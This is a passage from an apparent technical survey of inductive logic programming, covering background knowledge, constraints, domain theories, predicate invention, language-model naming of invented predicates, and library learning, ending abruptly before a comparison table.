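If `female` is missing instead, no rule fits all the examples unless it names Mary. Everything else in the background knowledge about Mary is also true of Tom, so a rule that makes Mary Ann's daughter makes Tom her daughter too. Aleph, which tolerates errors, might still return `daughter(X,Y) :- parent(Y,X)`, which defines a child, or `daughter(X,Y) :- father(Y,X)`, which fits only Eve. Both score 1 on Aleph's default measure, and a reader who didn't already know what a daughter is could accept either one.

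### Irrelevant primitives

Supplying every predicate that might help can introduce inappropriate background knowledge. Lavrac, Gamberger and Jovanoski (1999) warn in *A study of relevance for learning in deductive databases* that such knowledge enlarges the search and can make the learned rules more complex or less accurate.

A rough calculation shows how irrelevant primitives can mislead a learner. Suppose the background knowledge includes 100 irrelevant properties, each of which holds for half of individuals at random. With five examples, each property has a 1 in 32 chance of separating the positives from the negatives perfectly, and the chance that at least one does is 96%. The system could then return a short, readable rule that fits the examples only by coincidence. With 20 examples, the chance that at least one property separates them perfectly falls to about 1 in 10,000.

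Experts can help with the choice of predicates without deciding in advance exactly which ones to include. In *An Empirical Study of the Use of Relevance Information*, Srinivasan, King and Bain (2003) found in biochemical data that an ILP system benefits if an expert ranks sets of predicates by relevance to the task, even if the ranking is partial.

Irrelevant knowledge can also build up automatically in systems that learn many tasks and save each learned program as a primitive for later tasks. Cropper (2019), in *Forgetting to Learn Logic Programs*, calls this problem "catastrophic remembering". His system, Forgetgol, learns programs with Metagol but regularly removes predicates from the list that new rules may use. It keeps their definitions because older programs may depend on them.

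Forgetting has a large effect on the search because the limit on the number of programs Metagol can write, (m·pʲ⁺¹)ⁿ, grows so quickly with the number of predicates p. If Forgetgol keeps a fraction r of the predicates, the limit shrinks by a factor of r⁽ʲ⁺¹⁾ⁿ. For a program of four rules with two conditions each, removing half the predicates makes it 2¹² = 4,096 times smaller. The number of examples that the learner needs falls much less. Cropper uses the standard bound

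s ≥ (1/ε)(n ln m + (j+1)n ln p + ln(1/δ))

where s is a number of examples that is enough to keep the error below ε with probability 1 − δ. With four metarules, an error of 10% and a probability of 95%, going from 20 predicates to 10 reduces s only from 445 to 362.

Forgetgol chooses what to remove in one of two ways. Syntactical forgetting removes duplicates. It replaces invented predicates with their definitions and drops any predicate identical to one already on the list. Statistical forgetting estimates how likely a predicate is to be useful from the share of stored rules that use it, then compares the expected size of the search with and without it. In the example with 20 predicates, adding a useless one makes the search space 1.8 times larger, while adding a useful one makes it at least 20,000 times smaller. By Cropper's formula, the predicate is worth keeping if its estimated chance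 of being useful exceeds about 44%. With 1,000 predicates, the threshold is only about 1%, because adding one more enlarges the space only slightly.

Cropper tested Forgetgol on robot and Lego tasks. With more than 10,000 tasks, it outperformed learners that remembered everything and learners that forgot everything. These results don't show whether forgetting makes programs easier to read. Removing duplicates should help a reader, who no longer has to work out that two names mean the same thing. Removing a rarely used concept may make a program harder to read, because a program that needs the concept has to spell it out.

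### Wrong definitions

A primitive can also be relevant but wrong. Suppose someone defines `parent` in the daughter example but forgets fathers, so that only mothers count as parents. The usual rule then covers Mary but not Eve, and the system has to add another:

```
daughter(X,Y) :- female(X), parent(Y,X).
daughter(X,Y) :- female(X), father(Y,X).
```

The program gives the right answers, and a careful reader will wonder why it mentions fathers separately. But if all the positive examples had been daughters and their mothers, the system would have stopped at the first rule. That rule looks correct, but under it no man has a daughter. A reader could find the mistake only by checking the definition of `parent` or testing the rule on a father.

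A learner can tolerate some incorrect background knowledge if it tests that knowledge against the examples. In *The Utility of Knowledge in Inductive Learning*, Pazzani and Kibler (1992) describe FOCL, which can take a new condition from the supplied theory or find one through its own search. It scores both with the same measure. They found that FOCL can benefit even from a theory that is incorrect and incomplete. This protection depends on having examples that show where the theory is wrong.

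Familiar names can distract people from checking definitions. Here is Cropper and Dumančić's sorting program with more descriptive variable names:

```
sort(List,Sorted) :- empty(List), empty(Sorted).
sort(List,Sorted) :- head(List,Pivot), partition(Pivot,List,Low,High),
                     sort(Low,SortedLow), sort(High,SortedHigh),
                     append(SortedLow,SortedHigh,Sorted).
```

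Cropper and Dumančić's quicksort program can run forever because they define `partition` so that numbers equal to the pivot go into `Low`. To sort a list that contains only the number 5, the program makes 5 the pivot, puts it into `Low` and then has to sort the same list again. A correct version would set the pivot aside before splitting the list and put it back between the two sorted parts. Most programmers will recognise the program as quicksort and read on without noticing the error.

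### Readable names with opaque definitions

A reader can look up the definition of `parent` or `partition` and find the mistake, but this doesn't help with some primitives. In their mutagenicity paper, Srinivasan and colleagues point out that log P and LUMO conceal complicated laboratory tests and quantum mechanical calculations. A chemist knows what it means for a compound to have a LUMO of at most −1.145, but can't tell from the rule whether a particular compound's value is right. The facts about atoms are partly opaque too, because they include electrical charges that a modelling program estimated.

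Chemists can at least check log P by measuring it again in another laboratory, and a LUMO energy by recalculating it with other software, because both quantities are defined independently of the program that supplied them.

A neural classifier is harder to check. If a network decides from photographs which machine parts are worn, it may respond to wear, to rust or to the workbench where mechanics usually photograph worn parts, and the rule `class(fix) :- worn(X)` looks the same in all three cases. A repair shop can test the network on photographs that mechanics have labelled, but the resulting error rate doesn't define `worn`, and it may change if the shop buys a new workbench. Errors also accumulate when a rule uses several classifiers. If three classifiers are each right 95% of the time, independently of one another, all three are right only 86% of the time.

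A reader inspecting a rule that uses `worn` can get no further than the name. But if a rule uses `number_of_pairs`, a reader who doubts the system's count can count the pairs on the board.

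## Constraints and domain theories

Background knowledge can also exclude or rank rules whose vocabulary is acceptable. People often know that some conclusion is impossible, or that a symptom can count towards an illness but never against it. They may also have a rough theory of the thing to be learned. In machine learning, a domain theory is background knowledge in the form of general rules or laws about a field.

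### Forbidden conclusions

An integrity constraint describes a situation that must never occur. Logic programmers write it as a rule without a head, which they call a denial:

`:- grandparent(A,A).`

A hypothesis H satisfies the constraint that nobody is their own grandparent if B ∪ H does not entail `grandparent(a,a)` for any individual a. The declarations that users write for Aleph or Metagol restrict the form of a rule, whereas a denial like this one restricts its consequences, so the learner has to work out those consequences before it can apply the constraint.

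The denial excludes the grandparent program that makes Ann the grandparent of everybody, including herself. In the family of nine, this one denial replaces nine negative examples and reduces the number of relations that fit from 2⁷⁶ to 2⁶⁷. It also covers people who are not in the learner's data. However, it does not appear in the finished program, so a reader who wants to know why the system rejected some other rule has to look at the constraints as well.

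A false constraint can exclude the right answer. Suppose a user who is teaching a system what a cousin is forbids cousins to be married to each other:

`:- cousin(A,B), married(A,B).`

If the background knowledge includes Queen Victoria and Prince Albert, who were first cousins, every correct definition of `cousin` violates the constraint.

Some systems treat the examples themselves as constraints. *XAI-LAW* (Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues, 2026) uses answer set programming, a logic language in which a program can have one possible outcome, several or none. Each outcome is a set of atoms called an answer set. A denial removes every answer set in which its body is true. A positive example e becomes `:- not e`, which removes the answer sets that lack e, and a negative example becomes `:- e`.

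### Short programs and fast programs

Many hypotheses usually satisfy all the constraints, so the learner needs a way to rank them. Metagol and Popper prefer small programs. ILASP, the learner that Dovier and colleagues use, can also tolerate errors by attaching a penalty to each example, and it minimises

length of H + total penalty of the examples that H fails to cover.

If every penalty is 3, ILASP will add a rule of length 5 to cover two odd cases, but not to cover only one. By setting the penalties, the user therefore decides how many exceptions become rules that somebody has to read.

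Cropper and Dumančić note that ILP systems can search for the program with the lowest running time instead of the shortest one. If a system has the primitives for both of the sorting programs described earlier, it will select the one that tries one ordering after another when it minimizes length. If it minimizes running time instead, it will select a correct version of quicksort, which is longer and harder to understand.

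### Evidence that counts in one direction

A monotonicity constraint fixes the direction in which a factor may affect a prediction. If a higher x means more of a risk factor, a risk score f must satisfy

f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever x ≤ x′,

with all other factors held equal. For a model that predicts probabilities, the corresponding condition is that P(Y > y | X = x) never falls as x rises, whatever the threshold y. *Human-Guided Learning for Probabilistic Logic Models* gives the example that higher blood pressure raises the risk of a heart attack. A doctor can supply this knowledge without knowing by how much the risk rises.

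Altendorf, Restificar and Dietterich (2012), in *Learning from Sparse Data by Exploiting Monotonicity Constraints*, use knowledge of monotonic relationships to shrink the effective hypothesis space when training data are scarce. For example, four yes-or-no risk factors allow 65,536 ways to divide patients into high and low risk, but only 168 of these are monotone in all four factors. With five factors, requiring monotonicity reduces the number from about 4.3 billion to 7,581.

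### Screening rules for dementia

Experts may also find monotone rules more acceptable. Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (2001) tested this in *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* by running a rule learner with and without monotonicity constraints and asking experts how willing they would be to use the results. The first version of the experiment, reported in *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases* (Pazzani, Mani and Shankle, 1997), used records from an Alzheimer's disease registry to distinguish normal patients from mildly impaired ones. The records contained each patient's age, sex, years of education and scores on the individual questions of two short memory and orientation tests. Clinicians normally add up the errors on such a test and apply a threshold.

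The learner was FOCL, which adds one condition at a time and chooses the condition that best separates the remaining patients. Without constraints, it learned this list from 300 records:

1. A patient with more than 5 years of education who knows neither the date nor the name of a nearby street is normal.
2. Otherwise, a patient over 86 who needed more than two attempts to repeat an address is normal.
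3. Otherwise, a patient with more than 9 years of education who made fewer than two mistakes when recalling the address is normal.
4. Everyone else is impaired.

For example, a 70-year-old with eight years of education who knows neither the date nor the street matches the first rule, which classifies her as normal. If she knew the date, none of the first three rules would apply, and the list would classify her as impaired.

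To prevent this, the user declares the direction of each variable's effect, and FOCL drops every condition that contradicts that direction before it compares the rest. When it learns rules for normal patients, for example, it may set an upper limit on the number of mistakes but never a lower limit. Pazzani and colleagues also declared that the likelihood of impairment rises with age and falls with education. They split the data at random 50 times into 210 training and 105 test records. For the ratings, they learned 16 lists of each kind from random subsets of 200 records and printed each list on a separate sheet. Two neurologists read the sheets in random order and rated from 0 to 10 how willing they would be to follow each list in screening.

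| | Without constraints | With constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test records | 90.6% | 90.7% |
| Conditions per list | 4.65 | 4.30 |
| Conditions that violate a constraint | 2.13 | 0 |
| First neurologist's average rating | 3.25 | 5.56 |
| Second neurologist's average rating | 0.25 | 2.38 |

The constrained rules were no less accurate, because the data supported many rule lists about equally well. Pazzani and colleagues cite an exhaustive search that found over 25,000 decision trees consistent with one set of 20 examples. FOCL chooses the later conditions of a rule from the few patients who meet the earlier ones, and in a small group an uninformative question can easily look informative by chance.

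Before FOCL's optimisation step, an unconstrained list had an average of 18.63 conditions, 12.13 of which violated a constraint. Optimisation removed most of them, but nearly half of the remaining conditions still violated a constraint. The neurologists' ratings correlated more strongly with the number of violations (0.43 and 0.62 in magnitude) than with the number of conditions (0.21 and 0.02).

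Both differences in ratings are significant at p < 0.001, but the tests treat the 16 pairs of lists as the sample, so the results can't be generalized to neurologists other than these two. The first had worked on the project for about a year and knew that its aim was to produce comprehensible rules. The second had no connection with the project and gave the constrained lists an average of 2.38 out of 10, which suggests that this neurologist would not have used most of them either.

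The 2001 study added a second problem, assessing the risk of what doctors then called mental retardation. On both data sets, the constrained rules were at least as accurate as the unconstrained ones, and the experts were on average more willing to use them.

In 1997, Pazzani and colleagues also reversed every constraint, so that FOCL had to treat youth and correct answers as signs of dementia. Accuracy fell significantly, but only to 88.1%, which amounts to between two and three more errors in a test set of 105 patients. Anyone who read the rules would notice the reversal immediately, but it could be easy to miss from the accuracy alone.

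### Accepting a rule and understanding it

Although the 1997 paper has "comprehensible" in its title, its survey measured willingness to follow a rule, not the ability to apply it. Anybody can apply the rule that a patient who knows neither the date nor the street is normal, but neurologists reject it because they understand what it means. *Towards an early warning system for monitoring of cancer patients* similarly reports that medical experts found all seven of its learned rules easy to interpret but considered only six reasonable and useful.

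A rule can also satisfy every constraint and still be odd. One of the constrained dementia lists classifies anyone with more than 17 years of education as normal. The rule's direction agrees with what the researchers declared, but a person with that much education would pass the screening even if they could not answer any of the questions.

Experts' agreement with a rule is weak evidence for it if the system could only learn rules that fit their expectations. Pazzani and colleagues' version of FOCL could not use an excluded condition, however strongly the data supported it. This matters when the expected direction of an effect is wrong for some people. Being severely underweight or severely overweight raises the risk of death. If a system can only learn rules in which risk rises with weight, it cannot learn that underweight patients are at higher risk, and a doctor who shares the assumption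 will see nothing wrong with its rules.

Pazzani and colleagues acknowledge that violations of the constraints might lead to new insights. They planned to soften the constraints so that FOCL would prefer conditions that agree with the declared directions but could use others if none of these was informative enough. Comparing the learner's accuracy with and without the constraints also helps to check whether violations reflect a discovery. On the dementia data, the unconstrained lists were no more accurate, so there was little reason to think that their strange conditions did. But average accuracy can hide a real effect in a small group. An effect that concerned one patient in a hundred would change the result on a test set of 105 by about one percentage point.

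### Learning from a theory and one example

A domain theory can go further and supply a draft of the rule to be learned. In explanation-based learning, the system uses the theory to prove that a single example is positive, and then generalises the proof. Pazzani and Kibler use chess positions with a white king, a white rook and a black king. With White to move, a position is illegal if the black king is already in check, if the kings are next to each other or if two pieces share a square.

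One of their examples has the white king on c5, the rook on h1 and the black king on f1. An explanation-based learner would proceed as follows:

1. The theory classifies a position as illegal if the rook attacks the black king.
2. The rook attacks the black king if they are on the same rank and the white king is not between them.
3. The white king cannot be between them if it is on a different rank.
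4. The learner replaces the particular squares with variables and keeps only the conditions that the proof used.

Under the resulting rule, any position is illegal if the rook and the black king share a rank and the white king is on a different one. Because the theory already entails this rule, the learner needs only one example, and the rule is only as reliable as the theory.

### Learning from a faulty theory

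FOCL depends less on the theory because it scores every condition, including those that the theory suggests, by its information gain on the examples:

gain = t × [log₂(p₁ / (p₁ + n₁)) − log₂(p₀ / (p₀ + n₀))]

Here p₀ and n₀ are the numbers of positive and negative examples the rule covers before FOCL adds the condition, p₁ and n₁ are the numbers afterwards, and t is the number of positive examples still covered. In one chess experiment, FOCL started with 233 positive and 408 negative examples. It would choose a condition that kept 80 positives and no negatives, which would score about 117, over one that kept 150 positives and 100 negatives, which would score about 108.

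Pazzani and Kibler put four errors into the chess theory. The rook could attack only along files, kings could attack like knights, a king could attack anything on its rank, and the rule against the white king and rook sharing a square applied only if the black king was on a neighbouring file. The faulty theory classified 76.2% of positions correctly. It could not explain why the position with the rook on h1 is illegal, because the rook attacks along a rank there. FOCL still learned a definition that was correct on all 10,000 test positions. It filled in the missing attack from the examples, ignored rules that covered too many legal positions, added conditions to rules that were too broad, and deleted conditions from rules that were too narrow.

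How much a theory speeds up the search depends on whether it includes a draft definition of the target. With no theory but some restrictions on which variables could be compared, FOCL tested 1,296 candidate conditions. When it also received definitions of concepts such as a rook attacking a king, it tested 3,063. Pazzani and Kibler call it an undesirable consequence that "the more one knows, the slower one learns". But when they added the top-level definition of an illegal position, FOCL needed only 72 tests, or 705 when the theory contained the four errors.

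None of this necessarily helps a reader. FOCL normally expands the theory's concepts into the basic predicates, so "the rook attacks the king" guides the search but appears in the learned rule only as conditions about equal ranks and adjacent files. FOCL also leaves the original theory unchanged, so people who want to correct it must find the errors by comparing it with what FOCL learned.

### Checking equations against axioms

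Scientists face a similar choice when several equations fit the same measurements. AI-Descartes, which Cristina Cornelio and colleagues published in 2023, generates candidate equations from data and uses automated theorem proving to check whether they follow from axioms. One of its test cases was Kepler's third law, which in Newton's version gives the time p that two bodies take to orbit each other at a distance d:

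p = 2π √(d³ / (G(m₁ + m₂)))

G is the gravitational constant, and m₁ and m₂ are the masses. Data on the planets barely show that the second mass belongs in the equation. Even Jupiter has only about a thousandth of the Sun's mass, and leaving out Jupiter's mass changes the predicted period by 0.05%. For two stars of equal mass, the same omission makes the period 41% too long. Data on such stars aren't needed to choose between the equations, because only the one with both masses follows from Newton's laws.

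AI Hilbert, a 2024 system by Ryan Cory-Wright and colleagues, searches for an equation using the axioms and data together, provided that all the laws can be written as polynomials. It also returns a certificate that people can check by algebra. Suppose the axioms are F − ma = 0 (force is mass times acceleration) and a − g = 0 (a falling body accelerates at g). The law F − mg = 0 then has this certificate:

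F − mg = 1·(F − ma) + m·(a − g)

If both brackets are zero, so is the left side. The certificate proves that the law follows from the axioms, but the axioms may be false. If they contradict one another, AI Hilbert can limit how many it uses and select them with help from the data.

### Learning within the criminal code

A legal rule is different, because a court cannot discard an article of the criminal code when past verdicts fit badly with it. Dovier and colleagues encoded articles of the Italian Criminal Code by hand and kept them fixed, while ILASP learned additional rules from previous judgments. One encoded article defines theft by snatching:

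```
theft_snatch(R,V) :- theft(R,V,C), res_violence(R,C),
                     not person_violence(R,V).
```

R is the offender, V is the victim and C is the stolen object. The rule applies if R used force on the object but not on the victim. If R used violence against the victim, the crime is robbery.

The law does not always determine which side of this line a case falls on. A bag held tightly against the body is hard to take without using force on its owner, but the code gives no scale for tightness. Dovier and colleagues represent this by allowing several levels of adherence, each of which produces a separate answer set. Evidence then works like an integrity constraint. If a photograph shows a gap between the victim's handbag and waist, the user adds a denial that removes the levels inconsistent with that gap.

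This vagueness also limits what the learned rules can establish. ILASP counts an example as covered if at least one answer set matches it. A learned rule may therefore show that a verdict was possible under the code without showing that the code required it. Cautious reasoning, a stricter standard, would require every answer set to match.

Learned rules also have a different legal status from the articles, since Italian courts may treat earlier judgments as suggestions but not as part of the code. Dovier and colleagues attach a marker predicate to each learned rule, so users can see whether a conclusion depends on a precedent or only on the articles. FOCL's output does not mark which conditions came from the theory and which from the examples.

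Encoded laws can also contradict each other. In classical logic, a contradiction entails everything, so every hypothesis would entail every example, including the negative ones it should exclude. In answer set programming, a contradictory program has no answer set, so it covers no examples, which gives the user a reason to look for the conflict. Dovier and colleagues point out that some other legal reasoning tools, which work backwards from a question, may return an answer even when the program as a whole is contradictory. A lawyer who reads only the explanation of that answer may see a valid chain of rules and no sign of the contradiction.

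## Invented predicates and their names

Some ILP systems can create predicates that the background knowledge doesn't define, which is called predicate invention. For example, a system given only mother and father relations may create a predicate that means "parent". An invented predicate often makes the program shorter, but the system gives it a placeholder name such as `p1` or `inv_2`, so the reader has to work out what it means.

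### How Metagol invents "parent"

Metagol can write its three-rule grandparent program because it may fill the blanks in its templates with new symbols as well as known predicates. It could proceed as follows:

1. To prove that Ann is Amelia's grandparent, Metagol takes the chain metarule, `P(A,B) :- Q(A,C), R(C,B)`, and puts a new symbol, `p1`, in place of both Q and R.
2. Nothing defines `p1` yet, so Metagol starts a definition with its other template, `P(A,B) :- Q(A,B)`, and puts `mother` in place of Q. Ann is Amy's mother and Amy is Amelia's, which completes the proof.
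3. The next example is Steve and Amelia. Steve is nobody's mother, so Metagol adds a second rule for `p1`, this time with `father`.
4. The other two examples, Steve and Spongebob and Linda and Amelia, follow from the rules it already has.

The result is:

```
grandparent(A,B) :- p1(A,C), p1(C,B).
p1(A,B) :- mother(A,B).
p1(A,B) :- father(A,B).
```

This program has 7 atoms, and the four-rule program has 12. The difference grows quickly with the number of generations. A relation that spans n generations takes (n+1)·2ⁿ atoms without the invented predicate, but only n+5 with it. For great-grandparents, that is 8 atoms instead of 32. For a grandfather, who must be male, the invented predicate makes the program slightly longer (7 atoms instead of 6).

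Metagol also invents predicates because its templates are too small for the rule it needs. To find the third character of a word, a program has to apply `tail` twice and then `head`, but the chain metarule has room for only two conditions. Metagol can split the work in two ways:

```
third(A,B) :- tail(A,C), p1(C,B).
p1(A,B) :- tail(A,C), head(C,B).

third(A,B) :- p1(A,C), head(C,B).
p1(A,B) :- tail(A,C), tail(C,B).
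```

In the upper program, `p1` means "the second character", and in the lower one it means "what remains after the first two characters". Both programs are correct and equally long, so a preference for short programs doesn't determine which meaning `p1` will have.

### Inventions built on inventions

In *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?*, Schmid, Zeller and colleagues call a predicate public for a group of people if everyone in the group already knows it, and private otherwise. LUMO energy is public among chemists but private to most other people, and a placeholder like `p1` is private to everyone.

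A program with an invented predicate is still faithful, and readers can get rid of the invention by replacing it with its definition. If they do this for `p1` in the grandparent program, they get back the four rules about mothers and fathers. The replacement becomes impractical when a system defines one invention in terms of another:

```
p4(A,B) :- p3(A,C), p3(C,B).
p3(A,B) :- p2(A,C), p2(C,B).
p2(A,B) :- p1(A,C), p1(C,B).
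p1(A,B) :- mother(A,B).
p1(A,B) :- father(A,B).
```

These five rules define an ancestor exactly eight generations back. Written with only `mother` and `father`, the definition of `p4` takes 256 rules with eight conditions each. That is too many to read, so a reader has to work out what each invented predicate means, starting with `p1`. Someone who recognises `p1` as "parent" and `p2` as "grandparent" can check each rule separately. But a mistake about one predicate affects every predicate defined from it. A reader who took `p2` for "great-grandparent" would conclude that `p4` goes back twelve generations.

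### Testing placeholder names on students

Schmid and colleagues tested whether inventions and familiar names help people in April 2016. Their participants were 78 cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück who had all passed a course on Prolog. Each student studied a family tree and four programs, which defined grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor, always in that order. The researchers called the defined relation `p` every time and varied three things:

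- The rules used either public names (`mother` and `father`) or private ones (`q1` and `q2`, with an abstract tree instead of a family).
- The program either did or did not use an invented predicate, `p1`, for "parent".
- The students had to suggest a meaningful name for `p` either before or after they answered questions about it.

This is a 2×2×2 design. Each student saw only one kind of name and one order of questions, but two of the four programs contained `p1` and two did not. Each program had seven questions. Five asked whether `p` held between two individuals, and two asked for whom it held, as in `p(john,X)`.

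Students who named the relation correctly also answered more of the seven questions correctly:

| Relation | Named correctly | Average score | Named incorrectly | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 students | 6.68 | 46 students | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 50 students | 6.56 | 23 students | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 students | 6.76 | 18 students | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 32 students | 5.75 | 39 students | 3.08 |

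All four differences are significant at p < 0.001. The few students who offered no name did worse still. But the students who understood a program could both name it and answer questions about it, so the table doesn't show that finding a name improves understanding. The order of the questions is better evidence, and students who had to think of a name first did not generally score higher.

Public names seemed to help. Average scores were higher with `mother` and `father` for all four relations, although the difference was significant only for grandfather (p = 0.03) and nearly so for great-grandparent (p = 0.069).

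The evidence that invention helps is weaker. The benefit should be largest for great-grandparent, where `p1` cuts the program from eight rules to three. There, students answered about 1.6 more questions out of seven correctly with the invention, but only if they had private names and did not have to name the relation until afterwards. Even then, the effect was marginal (p = 0.09).

The two versions of the grandfather program, as Schmid and colleagues print them, define different relations. The version without `p1` makes X the father of one of Y's parents. The version with it has the rule `p(X,Y) :- p1(X,Z), father(Z,Y)`, which makes X a parent of Y's father, so it includes one grandmother and leaves out one grandfather. If the students saw the programs in this form, "grandfather" was the wrong name for the version with `p1`. This may partly explain why twice as many students misnamed grandfather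 as misnamed grandparent.

The experiment also left out the most important comparison for naming inventions, because no student saw a program in which the invented predicate was called `parent`. It compared an unnamed invention with no invention, so the results don't measure how much a good name would add. The students also already knew all four relations, whereas readers can't recognise an invented concept that is new to them.

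### Asking language models for names

A person who understands a definition can replace its placeholder name by hand, which is how `win_2_1_1` became `safe` in the Noughts and Crosses example. This takes time and, in technical fields, an expert. Gentili, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models*, tried to automate the renaming. They gave seven language models sets of rules containing placeholders and asked each model three times to name every placeholder. Each model then chose the best of its own suggestions, and several models acted as judges, giving 1 for a correct and precise name, 0.5 for one that was too general and 0 for a wrong one.

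The larger models did well on familiar material. GPT-4o named all five predicates in a set of family relations and 15 of 16 in a set of arithmetic rules. Two small models, FalconMamba and Falcon3, named none of the family relations correctly. Gentili and colleagues wrote most of these rules by hand and then removed the names, so most of the predicates were not really invented. They acknowledge that the models may have seen similar programs in training. They also tested one program that Popper had learned, in which `inv1` covers two-way and one-way roads, and four of six models found an acceptable name for `inv1`.

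They also removed 24 names from the rules that define rings and chemical groups in the mutagenicity data. They call this attempt unsuccessful and say an expert would have to judge the suggestions.

Some of the suggested names are plausible but describe a different concept from the one in the definition:

| What the definition covers | Suggested name | What the name implies |
|---|---|---|
| A is B's mother or father | `ancestor` | Grandparents count too |
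| A single road leads from A to B | `is_connected` | Longer routes may count too |
| Six atoms form a ring, with any types of bond | `aromatic_hexagonal_bond_pattern` | Only aromatic rings count |
| One number divided by another | `compute_lcm_from_gcd` | The predicate works only for least common multiples |

The last of these comes from a rule that multiplies two numbers and divides the product by their greatest common divisor. For 4 and 6, that is 24 divided by 2, or 12. The suggested name describes what the division is for in this one rule. The judging models scored it higher than `divide`, by 0.875 to 0.625, but 14 people who scored the same names preferred `divide`, by 0.64 to 0.50. People make this kind of mistake too. Eight of the 14 gave `ancestor` full or half marks as a name for "parent".

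A single word may also leave it unclear which argument is which. Most models read the arithmetic predicate `divisor` as some form of "divisible". Gentili and colleagues point out that this is the opposite relation, since 3 is a divisor of 12 but is not divisible by 12. They also marked `divides` as wrong, although "3 divides 12" and "3 is a divisor of 12" mean the same thing.

A misleading name can be worse than a placeholder, because a reader who sees a placeholder at least knows to check the definition. Participants in this study only scored the names and never had to apply the rules, so the study doesn't show whether the names made the programs easier to use or caused errors.

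### Inventing and naming at the same time

If a language model invents the predicate itself, it can choose the name and the definition together. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ADVENT*, describe a system that does this for Aleph, which cannot invent predicates. ADVENT first checks quickly whether the existing vocabulary is rich enough to find any pattern in the examples. If it isn't, the system goes through a loop:

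1. A language model sees the available predicates, five positive examples and two negative ones, and proposes new predicates with names and Prolog definitions.
2. Prolog tries to load and run each definition. If this fails, the model gets the error message.
3. Prolog applies the working definitions to a sample of examples and lists the results separately for positives and negatives.
4. The model uses the results to revise its proposals, for at most three rounds in all.

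Aleph then learns a rule from the enlarged vocabulary. ADVENT also stores successful inventions and rules in a pool that the model can use in later tasks.

Yu and colleagues tested ADVENT on nine kinds of poker hand, from one pair to a royal flush. Language models have already learned the rules of poker, so the researchers disguised the hands as trains. Each card became a car, with its suit shown as a shape and its rank as a load number. When they asked the model what the data described, its output described the data as a well-known puzzle about trains. When they used neutral labels such as X₁ and X₂ instead, it immediately identified the game as poker.

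Aleph on its own learned six of the nine concepts when every card had a fixed position. Even then, it needed ten rules for one pair, one for each way to choose two positions out of five. Without fixed positions, it learned none. It could require two cards of the same rank, but it had no way to require that they be different cards, and every card has the same rank as itself. The language model supplied the missing condition:

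```
has_duplicate_rank(Hand) :- exist_card(Hand,C1), exist_card(Hand,C2),
                            C1 \= C2, rank(C1,R), rank(C2,R).
one_pair(Hand) :- has_duplicate_rank(Hand).
```

The sign `\=` means the two cards are different. A user could have put this condition into the background knowledge, so Aleph's score of zero partly reflects its limited vocabulary.

| Method, without fixed card positions | Success rate |
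|---|---|
| Aleph alone | 0 of 9 concepts |
| With inventions that nobody checks | 58% |
| With inventions that the language model criticises itself | 73% |
| With inventions that Prolog checks (ADVENT) | 80% |
| ADVENT without the pool of earlier inventions | 67% |

The percentages are averages over seven language models, each of which tried every concept five times. Prolog's checks helped the weaker models most, raising one from 31% to 93%. Self-criticism was less reliable and lowered one model's success rate from 62% to 49%. In one attempt at the concept "one pair" with Prolog's checks, the model first proposed a predicate about cards of the same suit, but Prolog's results showed that this was also true of negative examples. In the next round, the model had Prolog list each card's suit and rank, which made the repeated ranks easy to see.

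Prolog treats a predicate's name as an arbitrary symbol, so its checks don't show whether the name is accurate. If the model had called its predicate `has_duplicate_suit`, every test would have given the same result. The invented name is accurate here, but the target's name, `one_pair`, is not. The rule defines "at least a pair", so it also classifies three of a kind and a full house as `one_pair`, because both contain two cards of the same rank. Yu and colleagues took the negative examples for each concept only from weaker hands, so nothing in the data for one pair contradicted the rule, and they counted it as correct.

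Yu and colleagues describe the learned rules as interpretable, but they didn't test them on people. The model worked with cars and load numbers, and they translated its rules back into poker terms before printing them, so `has_duplicate_rank` is not the name the model produced. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) cites ADVENT as progress but considers predicate invention by language models a research programme rather than a completed result.

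### Whether systems reuse what they invent

An invented concept shortens a program only if the program uses it more than once. Suppose a single rule with d conditions defines the concept and the program uses it k times. Writing out the conditions each time takes k·d atoms, while naming the concept takes k + d + 1, including the definition. If the concept is used only once, the named version is two atoms longer. It might still be easier to read if the name is good, just as a heading helps a reader through a long text.

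Program synthesis researchers call the accumulation of reusable concepts library learning. DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, learned to edit text and draw pictures by building a library of increasingly complex functions that could use earlier ones. LILO, a 2023 system by Gabriel Grand and colleagues, added a language model to name and describe the functions in its library. Later systems had language models create the whole library, often for mathematics, and their developers reported that this improved accuracy.

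Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, examined whether two of these later systems reused what they had learned. LEGO-Prover turns informal proofs into formal ones that a computer can check, and it stores lemmas, smaller results that might help with other proofs. It learned over 20,000 lemmas, of which 1,233 reached the part of the system that wrote the successful proofs. One lemma appeared word for word in two solutions, and none appeared in three. TroVE, which writes Python functions to solve mathematical problems, learned 15 functions and reused two of them, `is_prime` and `is_perfect_square`, a total of three times in 3,201 questions. It did better on three of the four subjects tested when it couldn't use its library.

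*LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025) offers a simpler explanation for LEGO-Prover's higher accuracy: it uses more computation. Each attempt uses about six times as much as a simpler method without a library, or 14 times with one of the language models. With GPT-4o and the same number of attempts, LEGO-Prover solved 29.3% of a sample of problems and the simpler method 23.1%. With the same computing budget, LEGO-Prover solved 23.8%, and its lead over the simpler method was within the margin of error.

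These studies did not test DreamCoder or LILO, and the problems may have offered little to reuse. In their earlier paper, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that the questions they gave TroVE were too varied, and that Python's standard libraries already covered what the questions had in common. Poker hands overlap much more. A straight flush is both a straight and a flush, and ADVENT's pool of earlier inventions raised its success rate on that concept by 31 percentage points. For an ordinary flush, which needs only one simple condition, the pool lowered the success rate by nine points. *DreamProver* (2026) reports that a newer theorem prover, which regularly merges and prunes its lemmas, performs better on later problems with the resulting library.

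## How comprehensibility is measured

Many researchers use a learned program's size to judge whether people can read it, which a computer can measure without human participants. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) list the usual measures as the number of rules, their length and the total number of conditions. Muggleton and colleagues use textual size, the number of times predicates, functions and variables occur in the program.

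These counts don't always agree. The table compares the two grandparent programs, one written with only `mother` and `father` and the other with the invented predicate `p1`:

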